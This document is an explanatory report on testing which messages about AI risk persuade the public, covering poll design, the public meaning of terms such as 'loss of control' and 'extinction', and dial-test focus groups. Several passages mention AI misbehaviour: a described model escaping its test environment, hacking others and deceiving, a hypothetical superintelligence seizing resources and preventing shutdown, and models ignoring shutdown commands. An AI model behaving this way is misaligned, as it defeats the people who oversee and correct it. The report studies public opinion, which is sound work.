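# Testing which messages about AI risk persuade people over the long term

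## What is tested, and what counts as persuasion

Message testing means showing a text, speech or video to a sample of people before a wider public sees it, to find out how it changes their opinions. Political campaigns, advertisers and health agencies have done this for decades. More recently, advocacy groups, research organisations and polling firms have started testing warnings about artificial intelligence (AI). These warnings range from faked videos and lost jobs to the possibility that people lose control of AI systems more capable than they are and humanity dies out as a result.

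People who send messages about AI risk disagree about which words build lasting support. Some prefer "AI safety", while others prefer "loss of control", "superintelligence" (AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task) or "extinction". Surveys and experiments can settle part of this dispute if the tester knows exactly how two messages differed and has decided which answers would count as success.

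### Four variables in one sentence

Take an invented message:

> A computer scientist says that superintelligence could put millions of people out of work, so Congress should require safety tests before any release.

The message combines a messenger (the computer scientist), a term (superintelligence), a theme (the harm it is about, here unemployment), and a policy (safety tests). A tester can change any one of these without changing the others.

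| What changes | The new sentence |
|---|---|
| Term | A computer scientist says that *advanced AI* could put millions of people out of work, so Congress should require safety tests before any release. |
| Theme | A computer scientist says that superintelligence could *wipe out humanity*, so Congress should require safety tests before any release. |
| Messenger | A *trade union leader* says that superintelligence could put millions of people out of work, so Congress should require safety tests before any release. |
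| Policy | A computer scientist says that superintelligence could put millions of people out of work, so Congress should *ban its development*. |

If people are randomly assigned to read either the original message or a version that differs only in using the term "advanced AI", and the two groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the change of term caused the difference. The cause is unclear when a test compares a scientist who wants superintelligence banned before it kills everyone with a union leader who wants advanced AI tested before it takes jobs. One message may well win, but the result could be due to the speaker, the term, the policy or the threat. A campaign choosing between two finished speeches is usually in this position. It learns which speech to give, which may be all it needs, but it has no grounds for reusing the winning speech's term in the next one.

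Some terms can't be tested separately from a message's theme. "Extinction" names the problem by naming the harm, so replacing "AI safety" with "extinction" changes the theme as well as the term, even if the rest of the sentence stays the same.

### Five outcomes

A message about AI risk can be tested for its effect on five outcomes. Understanding is whether people can correctly say what the message claims or what AI systems can do. Concern is how worried they are. Salience is how important they find the issue compared with others, such as prices or health care. Policy support is whether they say they favour a policy. Action is what they do afterwards, such as signing a petition, donating, writing to a legislator or changing their vote. The persuasive effect on each outcome is the average difference in answers or actions between people who saw the message and a comparable group who did not.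 A message can affect some of these outcomes without affecting the others.

The evidence is poor that understanding AI's possible harms makes people more concerned about them, let alone that it leads people to act. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an experiment that the website Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025 with 403 people in the US, who rated their concern about 16 of these harms. The experiment randomly assigned 200 of them to read a one-sentence definition of each harm, while the other 203 read the same sentence plus a longer description with examples. The description for superintelligence, for instance, explained how a system with the goal of making as much money as possible might take over the planet's resources and prevent anyone from stopping it. On a scale from 0 to 4, average concern was 0.14 higher in the group that read the longer descriptions, a difference too small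 to distinguish from chance. This doesn't prove that explaining never works, because a sample of that size could miss a small real effect and 74% of the participants already claimed at least moderate knowledge of AI.

Correlations can give too favorable an impression of what informing people achieves. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents a survey of 2,000 US adults. The institute works to steer technology away from extreme risks, so it has a stake in the answers. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran the interviews, gives the full results. The firm also scored respondents on their knowledge of current AI capabilities. Among high scorers, 79% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low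 scorers. But 46% of people who *described themselves* as having advanced or expert knowledge supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of low scorers. Neither comparison shows what an informative message would do, because all respondents read the same short descriptions of advanced AI and their knowledge was not randomly assigned.

People who worry about AI also don't necessarily support policies to stop it. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports a September 2026 CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 US adults. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the country needs AI to compete and must develop it faster than China, and they also expected medical and scientific breakthroughs. A message that made these people more afraid would still have to address their reasons for continuing to develop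 AI.

The widest gap is between support and salience. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) in which about eight in ten US adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. In an AP-NORC survey from the same month, only 35% counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Because support is already so high, a message has much more room to raise salience than support, but a questionnaire that measures only support would miss any gain in salience.

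People can also hold a strong opinion without acting on it when they vote. In exit polls for the November 2026 US midterms, most self-identified Republicans opposed a new AI data centre in their area but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates, while most opponents of data centres overall backed Democrats, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

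Naming the main outcome before the test begins helps prevent false positives. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, a message that has no effect has about a 23% chance of appearing to change at least one of five independent outcomes (1 − 0.95⁵). The chance is lower when the outcomes are correlated, but still high enough that a tester who picks the main outcome afterwards will report effects that don't exist.

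### Three questions inside "long term"

An advocate who asks whether a message works "over the long term" may want to know whether reading it once still affects people's opinions weeks later. To measure this, researchers survey the readers and the control group again and calculate retention, which is the later effect divided by the immediate one. In an invented example, 68% of readers support safety tests right after the message, compared with 60% of the control group, an effect of 8 percentage points. A month later the figures are 63% and 61%, so the effect is 2 points and retention is 25%. Researchers have to survey the control group again because a month of news may have changed opinions in both groups. If they followed only the readers, they would attribute that change to the message.

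Campaigns usually show people a message more than once. Each repetition might restore an effect that had faded, persuade people further, or bore them, and measuring how much of the effect lasts after a single reading doesn't show which. Finding out requires an experiment that randomly assigns people to see the message once, three times or ten times over the same period.

The meaning of the term itself may also change between 2026 and 2030. A phrase can become one party's slogan, or become associated with a particular company or accident. Researchers can't observe that in an experiment that finishes this year. They can only ask fresh samples the same question year after year, ideally an open one ("what does this phrase bring to mind?"), and compare the answers. A term could do very well on retention and repetition and still be a bad choice for an organisation that plans to use it for years.

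### The public that messages now reach

In the United States, which has the most extensive polling, many people are already uneasy about AI before they hear a new message about its risks. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, while 9% were more excited than concerned. By October, 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos in which 57% thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good.

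Someone with only a faint worry about AI would still count as "more concerned than excited" if they felt no excitement. The research organisation Rethink Priorities tracks US opinion in a survey named Pulse. In early 2025, it asked roughly 5,600 adults how much they worried about AI's impact, and 56% answered "only a little bit" or "not at all". That survey is more than a year older than Pew's, so some of the difference may reflect a real change in opinion.

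In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 33% of respondents saw a "high risk" of extinction from the growth of AI. The share who think extinction is possible at all is presumably larger, since a person can take the danger seriously and still call the risk moderate. Democrats (40%) were more likely than Republicans (24%) to see a high risk. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and remarks like that can make a term partisan.

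Other harms rank well above extinction. In the same poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of AI eliminating many jobs, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 54% of rising inequality. In Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears, which asks how afraid people are, AI "harming the political process" came third of all fears in 2026, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and AI "hurting the economy" came seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). The shares who were afraid or very afraid of these were 51.9% and 49.7%, respectively. The results don't show whether these fears have grown, because the researchers had never before included questions specifically about AI fears, as Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*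 notes.

Clearer Thinking's participants put misinformation first among the 16 harms, followed by scams and manipulation, then authoritarian control. Superintelligence came thirteenth. Only the top three and the last-placed harm, the suffering of AI systems, were clearly separated from the rest, so the ranks in between, including superintelligence's, are uncertain. In all of these studies, people rated harms that someone else had listed, so the results cannot show how they would have rated a harm that was left out. Travis M. notes that the Clearer Thinking study omitted the effects of data centres on local communities. A year later, AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in CBS News exit polls.

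People also distinguish between harm to the country and harm to themselves. In the Clearer Thinking study, 43% were more concerned about society than about their own lives, and 2.4% the reverse. Similarly, Pew found that 71% expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the US over the next two decades, while *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026), a Gallup report, found that 27% of workers worry about technology making their own job obsolete. A message about unemployment and the question that follows it therefore both have to make clear whose unemployment they mean.

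AI still ranks low compared with other issues. While 35% of voters counted it among the most important issues in their vote, 85% said the same of the economy, 84% of the cost of living, 69% of health care and 64% of the war with Iran, according to EconoTimes. When voters had to choose a single top issue on election day, about four in ten chose the economy and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That leaves roughly three in ten for all other issues, including AI.

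### How a question moves its answer

In October, 85% of respondents chose the economy, and in November about 40% did. The drop doesn't show that Americans cared less about the economy, because the October question allowed several answers and the November question allowed only one. The effect of question format is harder to spot in results about AI, because few readers know what number to expect.

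Extinction is a good case. Against the 33% who saw a high risk in October 2026 stands the survey that the Future of Life Institute published a year earlier, in which 66% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Public fear did not halve in between. The ABC/Post/Ipsos question was about how large the risk is. Bryson Gillette's was about whether the possibility counts against building the thing, and a person who puts the chance at one in a hundred can sensibly agree that it does. Bryson Gillette also had respondents read a description first, in which superhuman AI outmanoeuvres human organisations, improves itself, and might follow within months or even weeks of AI that matches human experts. (23% called extinction a *bad* reason not to develop it. Some of them probably tripped over the "not".)

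Those two polls differ in date, sample, description and question, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one of these. Rethink Priorities came much closer by varying the wording within one survey. Half of the respondents who rated statements about AI saw one that expressed concern about issues such as biased algorithms and privacy violations. The other half saw a version that contrasted those issues with more speculative harms. On a scale from −3 to +3, average agreement was 1.4 for the plain statement and 1.0 for the contrast. People who agreed with the contrast also tended to agree that AI poses significant danger, which makes little sense if they were choosing between present and future harms. Rethink Priorities suspects that the responses reflect a general tendency to worry about AI, and that the dispute over which harms to focus on is mostly among advocates.

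Differences between groups are more reliable than levels of agreement. A level such as "66% agree" depends heavily on the question. In a survey experiment, the people who read the message and the control group answer the same question, so subtracting one group's result from the other's removes most of the effect of a wording that inflates everyone's answer. Some of the effect remains because if 90% of the control group already agree, a message can add at most ten percentage points.

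## Choosing the words: what people hear in each term

Most of the terms campaigns use for the dangers of AI come from specialists, and voters usually hear them without the specialists' definitions. Seven are in wide use: "AI safety", "AI security", "loss of control", "existential risk", "extinction", "superintelligence" and "rogue AI". There is little evidence of what the public takes them to mean, and it consists mostly of polls whose questions happen to contain one of the terms, remarks by people who talk to voters, and a few experiments that swapped one word for another.

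Even "AI" brings different things to mind for different people. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults which technology they first thought of when they heard the term (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while 8% named robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*. So a voter who hears "AI safety" is probably more likely to think of ChatGPT than of a machine that escapes its makers.

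### "AI safety" and "AI security"

Specialists disagree about what counts as AI safety. Some use the term for research on preventing catastrophes from very capable AI systems. Others include any harm that AI does, from biased hiring software to self-driving car crashes. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that the definition affects which researchers count as experts and take part in public debate. Journalists sometimes use the narrow meaning. A Philadelphia Inquirer article (2026) about a Bay Area community that worries about extinction through superintelligent AI noted that people sometimes call this cause AI safety.

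No published study appears to have examined what the general public understands by "AI safety". Both words are ordinary, so listeners can take the term to refer to whatever harm they already have in mind, such as a chatbot giving a child dangerous advice. That vagueness may make the term more popular. In a pilot study by Rethink Priorities, about 1,200 UK adults read the names and short descriptions of several causes and rated how much they liked each. AI safety, pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction received the highest ratings, slightly ahead of climate change action. Because respondents also read descriptions, the result doesn't show how much the names affected the ratings.

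"AI security" in its narrower technical sense means protecting AI systems from theft, tampering and misuse. Governments also use the term for attacks that criminals or hostile states carry out with AI, and in 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Lay listeners may think of hackers, soldiers or China, but nobody seems to have surveyed them about it.

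The nearest evidence is a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely US voters in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It doesn't show whether the word "security" itself makes Republicans more supportive, because the proposals it tested differ in more than one word. Republicans were more favourable than Democrats to export controls on AI (72% to 61%), cybersecurity requirements for developers (71% to 65%) and government national-security testing of the most capable models (65% to 56%). But more Republicans supported mandatory *safety* testing before release (72%) than national-security testing.

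### "Loss of control"

"Loss of control" has several official definitions. The International AI Safety Report is a scientific review written by an international panel of experts with the backing of many governments. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), required only that there be no clear path to regaining control.

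The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a lower threshold for loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the code as referring to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". If a model ignored shutdown commands for an afternoon until an engineer cut the power, the incident might meet the European definition but would not meet the international one.

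Other specialists use "loss of control" to include cases in which no machine rebels. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes passively ceding control, where people hand over more and more decisions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption. It also criticizes the literature for often failing to define "control". Clearer Thinking avoided part of this confusion by asking about superintelligence and ceding control to AI as two separate harms.

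Voters may understand "loss of control" differently from people concerned about AI risk. In an online discussion among people with that concern, someone who had been canvassing for a political candidate reported, with surprise, that voters were open to the claim that "we could lose control over it". Someone replying questioned what those voters had agreed to, arguing that most hostility to AI concerns how companies, governments and employers use it, and that ordinary people take "loss of control" to mean having no say over that use.

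If the reply is right, the difference is large. Suppose an employer uses an AI system to monitor its staff and the system does exactly what the employer wants. A worker may feel that she has lost control, but this isn't loss of control under the International AI Safety Report's definition, because the employer still controls the system.

Some other evidence fits the reply's interpretation. *UK Compass* quotes Diane, a former teacher in Lancashire, as saying of AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." In Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words*, Americans described their worries without a list to choose from, and lack of regulation was among the most common, alongside job losses and misinformation. But people weren't asked about the phrase "loss of control" in either source. Another participant in the online discussion had the opposite experience, and said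 that ordinary people often ask whether AI will take over the world like Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. A few hundred open-ended survey answers would be better evidence than the anecdotes on both sides.

High agreement in a poll can't show what people hear in a term. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 84% agreed that losing control of increasingly powerful AI is a serious risk and that Congress should make sure someone deals with it. People could agree because they fear a runaway machine or because they fear the power of technology companies. The statement also combines two claims and gives respondents nothing to weigh against them.

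Bryson Gillette used less ambiguous wording, "AI systems becoming impossible to control", and 66% of respondents called this a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, the same share as for human extinction. All six risks on the list scored between 61% and 66%, so respondents hardly distinguished between losing control, concentrated power and extinction.

The ambiguity is harmless to a campaign for stricter rules on AI companies, since people who hear the phrase in either sense have a reason to support such rules. It could badly mislead a campaign for research on shutdown mechanisms, because people who resent having no say over AI gain nothing from a better off switch that the company controls.

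### "Existential risk" and "extinction"

Specialists use "existential risk" for human extinction and also for other permanent disasters, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. In everyday English, "existential" more often comes before "crisis" or "dread". The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, advises people to drop such jargon in its guide *How to discuss AI Risks*. It suggests "human extinction" or "worst-case outcomes" instead, and "keeping AIs under human control" in place of "AI alignment".

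The general advice to avoid jargon is sound, since jargon can be unfamiliar even to people in the field. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that only 21% of 111 AI experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. But a campaign that adopts either of the suggested replacements changes its claim as well as its wording. "Human extinction" leaves out every disaster that people survive, while "worst-case outcomes" could mean a bad recession.

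"Extinction" hardly needs explaining, but people may not believe AI could cause it. In a March 2025 YouGov poll cited by the Future of Life Institute, 37% of US adults were concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race.

The term "extinction" entered mainstream politics in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Several hundred AI researchers signed it. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) observes that the statement did not explicitly refer to loss of control. The statement did not say what would cause extinction, so readers had to imagine how AI might kill everyone.

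Rethink Priorities asked US adults about the statement that year, and 59% agreed while 26% disagreed. To find out why people disagreed, it then recruited 1,101 new participants from Prolific, a website that supplies paid survey respondents. Its paper *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses the comments of the 342 who rejected the statement. A comment could contain several reasons.

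| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | Typical argument |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36% | Climate change, war or pandemics matter more |
| Not extinction | 23.4% | AI may do harm but won't wipe out humanity |
| Not yet | 21.6% | Today's AI is too weak to be a threat |
| Control | 8.8% | AI does only what people program it to do |
| Benefits | 8.8% | Society should embrace AI for the good it can do |
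| Not capable | 5.0% | AI has no consciousness or emotions |
| Science fiction | 2.9% | The fear comes from films |

The top reason may come partly from the statement's wording, which compared AI with nuclear war. Many people objected to that comparison, and one called it "a little extreme". They might have accepted a sentence that stopped after "global priority". Younger people, who often brought up climate change, gave the top reason more often than older people (43.3% against 27.8%).

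The "not yet" comments show how a reaction to a term can become outdated. In 2023, one person argued that the danger seemed far off because Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't even take dictation reliably. The people in the "control" row understood the word much as specialists do but thought the machines would obey, so the phrase "loss of control" would need a supporting argument to persuade them.

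These percentages describe an unweighted sample of people who disagreed with the statement, so they don't generalize to the public. Rethink Priorities also cautions that people aren't always aware of why they hold an opinion. Someone who cites the comparison to nuclear war as their reason might still reject the statement without it.

Another of the Rethink Priorities pilots came closer to testing the word "extinction". About 1,400 US adults rated how much they would like a movement that devoted resources to various causes. For each cause, respondents read either a moderate description or a more controversial one, chosen at random, so roughly 700 people saw each version. For AI risk, the moderate description was about ensuring that advanced AI is safe through research and regulation, while the more controversial one was about preventing threats from advanced AI that could lead to human extinction.

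Across the causes, people generally liked the controversial versions less than the moderate ones. But the two did about equally well for pandemic preparedness, even though the controversial version mentioned the destruction of humanity, so a mention of mass death doesn't automatically put people off. With AI, only the moderate version promised research and regulation, and Rethink Priorities says it can't yet tell whether people dislike the word "extinction" or something else about such descriptions.

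*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, reports that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. That result is about the harm a message describes, so it doesn't show whether "existential risk" is a worse name for that harm than "extinction".

### "Superintelligence" and "rogue AI"

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes it from his 2014 book: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The definition doesn't involve danger or desires. A listener who doesn't know it could think the word is a marketing term, or that it means a very good chatbot or a villain.

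Pollsters rarely use a term without explaining it. Bryson Gillette described "superhuman AI" at length before asking about it, and the AI Policy Institute used the phrase "AI smarter than humans". Explaining the technology gives a better measure of what people think about it, but these polls can't show what the word "superintelligence" alone brings to mind.

An older survey suggests that people react to how capable the AI in a question is. In 2018, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, asked 2,000 US adults how much they supported developing AI, and then how much they supported developing "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform the typical person at almost all economically relevant tasks. Average support was 0.24 points lower for the more capable machines, on a five-point scale. The drop is statistically significant, but the two questions describe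 different technologies as well as using different terms.

"Rogue AI" has no settled technical definition and is used mainly by journalists. It implies defiance and probably reminds many listeners of a film. Engagious, a US opinion research firm, saw a similar reaction in August 2026 when it told focus groups about a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other organisations' systems. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that participants responded by mentioning *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*.

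The script itself had acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood, though, which invited the comparison. And when participants brought up films, they weren't dismissing the danger. According to Engagious, the story made catastrophic risks plausible to people who would otherwise have taken them for scaremongering. Films that people might cite as an objection to a hypothetical danger can become a convenient way to describe it once something similar has happened.

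The FrameWorks Institute, which researches how to communicate social issues, would rule out "rogue AI" for a different reason. Its *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) tells communicators to avoid metaphors that imply AI "thinks", "decides" or "knows" on its own. It recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data, and argues that this makes it easier to discuss power and accountability. An experiment can test whether such language changes anyone's opinion.

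### Experiments that change the words

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran that experiment in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Anthropomorphic language attributes human abilities to something that isn't human. The researchers edited published articles about large language models (the technology behind chatbots) and recommendation systems into two versions with the same substance. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

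Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited US participants from Prolific and randomly assigned each to one packet of seven to eight pages. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading the packet. After excluding people who did badly on a reading test, the researchers had 815 responses, 718 of them from the four packets in this comparison. They measured 13 outcomes, including whom people held responsible for harms, whether they feared losing control of AI, and whether they thought AI was good for society.

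The researchers analysed the answers using Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of "no effect" means that the data are ten times as probable if the wording makes no difference as they are if it does. An ordinary significance test can't provide this kind of support for "no effect", because finding no difference may only mean that the sample was too small.

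With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured "no effect" on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. Fear of losing control was among the 12, although the evidence on it was inconclusive for the language-model packets alone. Following the FrameWorks Institute's advice may therefore make descriptions of AI more accurate, but a single text is unlikely to change who gets the blame for AI's harms. Hou and colleagues leave open whether years of such language could have an effect.

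This null result could also mean that no text changes anyone's mind in half an hour. To rule that out, the researchers gave a fifth group a "Doomsday" packet of unedited excerpts about catastrophic risks, one of which compared future AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. The 97 people in this group's final sample became much more negative about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor in favour of a change about 147,000) and less confident in safety testing (Bayes factor 37). The result on loss of control was inconclusive.

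The Doomsday result is weaker evidence than the main comparison because Hou and colleagues checked only whether readers' answers had changed, without subtracting any change among people who had read something else. The questions about safety testing and loss of control also differed before and after reading, so some of the shift on safety testing could have come from the questions. (This problem cancels out in the main comparison because both groups answered the same questions in the same order.) The change on societal impact is too large to explain that way. Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style.

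GovAI's 2018 survey measured what people picture separately from what they think should happen. Each of the 2,000 respondents saw one of four terms, "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics", and picked which of ten applications use it. The term changed the answers for nine applications, including Google Search, driverless cars and industrial robots, but not for social robots. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the researchers used a stricter significance threshold to account for running ten tests.

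In a separate experiment in the same survey, respondents said whether "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots" should be carefully managed. The term made no detectable difference, but 82% of Americans agreed to some degree, which left little room for any term to raise agreement. People can picture different machines and still give the same answer about regulating them, so equal support for two terms in a poll doesn't mean that people understand them in the same way.

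The remaining Rethink Priorities pilot tested names for whole fields and movements, such as "longtermism", the view that positively influencing the distant future is a key moral priority. It randomly assigned about 2,100 US adults to three groups, which rated only the names, only the descriptions, or both together. Comparing the groups can show whether people dislike a name or the idea behind it.

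"Longtermism" did badly in all three groups, so a new name alone probably wouldn't be enough. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well in all three. The two had different descriptions, so comparing them doesn't test the names alone. Comparing "existential risk reduction" with "global catastrophic risk reduction" comes closer, because their descriptions were identical. People rated both more positively when they could read the description than when they saw only the name. Most names scored lower without a description because more people gave neutral ratings, perhaps not knowing what the names meant.

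Before the results came out, Rethink Priorities had people bet on six comparisons in online prediction markets. The markets got four wrong, including one that gave "effective giving" a 72% chance of beating "AI safety" among UK respondents. Six questions are too few to measure anyone's forecasting skill, but the misses are a fair reason to test a term before printing it on leaflets.

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read "loss of control" or "AI safety" in otherwise identical messages. Anyone who claims that one term persuades better is extrapolating from polls, evidence about other words, or experience.

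### Drafting candidates for a test

A research team can start with the process described in the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). The researchers first decided what each way of presenting the issue had to accomplish. They then brainstormed candidates, asked an advisory group of experts and partner organisations whether these were apt and usable, and revised them before testing on the public. Advisers can catch a term that is inaccurate or that no campaigner would agree to say, but they are poor judges of what a layperson hears because they learned the technical meaning long ago.

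The next step is a paraphrase check. Researchers show people the term in the kind of sentence where the public would meet it, and ask them to explain the sentence in their own words. For "loss of control", a useful follow-up is "Who would lose control, and of what?" Each person should see only one term, since someone who has just read about extinction will understand "AI safety" differently.

The open question has to come before any rating or definition. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) describes a survey of 200 US adults that sensibly asked for open-ended interpretations before structured ratings, but participants read definitions of "AI agent" and "social intelligence" first. Definitions help when researchers want everyone to rate the same thing, though in a paraphrase check they would give participants the answer.

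Fifty people per term is enough to discover misreadings. If one person in ten misreads a term in a particular way, the chance that at least one of 50 will do so is over 99% (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). But a sample of 50 gives only a rough estimate of how common a misreading is. If 30% of the 50 misread the term, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. Two people should sort the answers independently, with the term blacked out so they can't guess what the respondent was supposed to say.

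The team should decide in advance which readings of a term count as wrong, and how many misreadings disqualify it. A union that wants workers to have a say over AI might be happy if people take "loss of control" to mean that workers have no say. For a group worried about machines that resist shutdown, that's a misreading. The group could try "AI that nobody can switch off" instead, but it would need to run a paraphrase check on that phrase too.

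The terms that survive go into messages that differ in the term alone. This is harder than it sounds, because "AI safety" names something people want and "loss of control" something they fear. "Congress should fund AI safety" works as a sentence, while "Congress should fund loss of control" asks for a catastrophe. Adding the word "risk" lets them share a slot:

> Some computer scientists warn that AI systems could begin to act in ways that nobody can stop. They call this **a loss-of-control risk**. Congress should require companies to prevent it.

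"An AI safety risk", "an AI security risk", "a rogue AI risk" and "an existential risk" can be swapped for one another in the same sentence. "An extinction risk" also fits grammatically, but it implies deaths that the first sentence doesn't mention, so a fair comparison would need a description that mentions deaths in every version.

It's worth testing each pair with and without the description, because headlines and yard signs have no room for one. If "loss-of-control risk" beats "AI safety risk" only when the description is missing, its advantage probably comes from what people read into the words, and the campaign may lose that advantage once an opponent or a journalist explains the term.

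## Focus groups and dial tests

A campaign with several draft messages usually wants to watch people react to them before paying for a large survey. The traditional method is a focus group, in which a moderator leads a few people through a discussion. The Washington State government's guide *Focus Groups* recommends three to six people, three to five topics and 60 to 90 minutes.

People in a focus group remind one another of things. According to *Focus Groups*, a guide by the consultancy Kromatic, these associations bring out shared language and unspoken needs that one-on-one interviews often miss. The moderator can also ask follow-up questions. For example, if a participant takes "loss of control" to mean surveillance at work, the moderator can ask what she would call a machine that nobody can switch off.

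*Why Testing Your Message Outside the Beltway is Crucial* (Engagious, 2019) describes policy experts in Washington who are regularly surprised to learn that none of the participants have heard of something, or that the experts' own language is full of jargon.

### How a dial test works

A dial test adds a measurement to the discussion. While watching a video, each participant turns a dial between 0 and 100 to show how much they agree at that moment. According to Engagious' *Dial Testing Group vs. Focus Group*, the equipment reads every dial once a second. The moderator follows a printed script, writes down the group's average at the end of each sentence, and looks for jumps, drops and unexpected flat stretches. Online, viewers move a slider on the screen instead. Dialsmith's *What is Dial Testing?* explains that researchers can add a button for viewers to press when they would stop watching.

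In the typical session that Engagious described in 2018, participants first use their dials to answer questions about themselves and the issue. They then watch a staged debate in which one actress presents the client's message and another presents the best arguments against it. Afterwards they say whose side they took, and sometimes answer the opening questions again. The moderator replays the clips where the dial ratings jumped or dropped and asks why. Engagious then edits the script and usually runs a second round.

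Second-by-second ratings can reveal a single phrase that bothers people in a speech they otherwise like. When Engagious had voters rate President Trump's 2018 State of the Union address, Republicans' ratings rarely fell below 50%, but did so at the phrase "path to citizenship". A question about the whole speech would probably not have revealed that.

Clients receive the results as a two-part list. Language that scores above 70 goes under "What to Say", and language that scores below 60 or causes a significant dip goes under "What Not to Say". The list is easy to use, but it makes the scores look more exact than they are. If a sentence would average 65 among all conservatives, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 20 points, its average in a random group of ten would land above 70 or below 60 by chance about 43% of the time. An average can also hide a split,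 since six people at 90 and two at 10 have the same average as eight people at 70.

Dial tests also measure agreement rather than persuasion. "We should protect children" would score very high among people who already believed it, without changing anyone's mind. A sentence that moved sceptics from 10 to 40 would be listed under "What Not to Say" because 40 is still a low score.

### Two rounds on AI risk

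Engagious used dial tests on messages about AI risk on 28 and 29 July 2026, and again on 13 and 20 August. Each round included conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The script that Engagious recommends as a result has four parts:

1. **Present harms:** lost jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. **Emerging problems:** an AI system that escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception.
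3. **Future catastrophe:** people using AI to cause catastrophic harm or gain control over others, and AI threatening humans by itself.
4. **Government measures:** the Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks, AI labs would have to report worrying incidents, and companies would need a "kill switch". The US would tighten export controls on AI chips, states could pass safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would have more say over data centres.

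Engagious began with the theory that its script should start with present harms that already worried listeners, use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, and then turn to regulation. The theory is plausible, but the tests don't support it over any other, because Engagious reports no version that started with catastrophic risks or left out the present harms.

In July, participants supported all six measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Campaigners who want only these measures may therefore not need to convince anyone that AI could cause a catastrophe. They would still need to if they wanted support for more demanding measures, or wanted people to care more about catastrophic risks.

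The July script failed to make those risks plausible to conservatives. It gave listeners a reason to worry by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run the AI companies xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Liberals found the argument fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. Engagious doesn't explain the difference, and at least three explanations fit:

- Liberals may have needed less convincing, since Democrats are more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction from AI.
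- Conservatives may have distrusted the speakers, or suspected that an executive who calls his product dangerous is boasting about how powerful it is.
- Conservatives may have wanted evidence that something had already gone wrong. Engagious says that participants had viewed the danger as conjecture.

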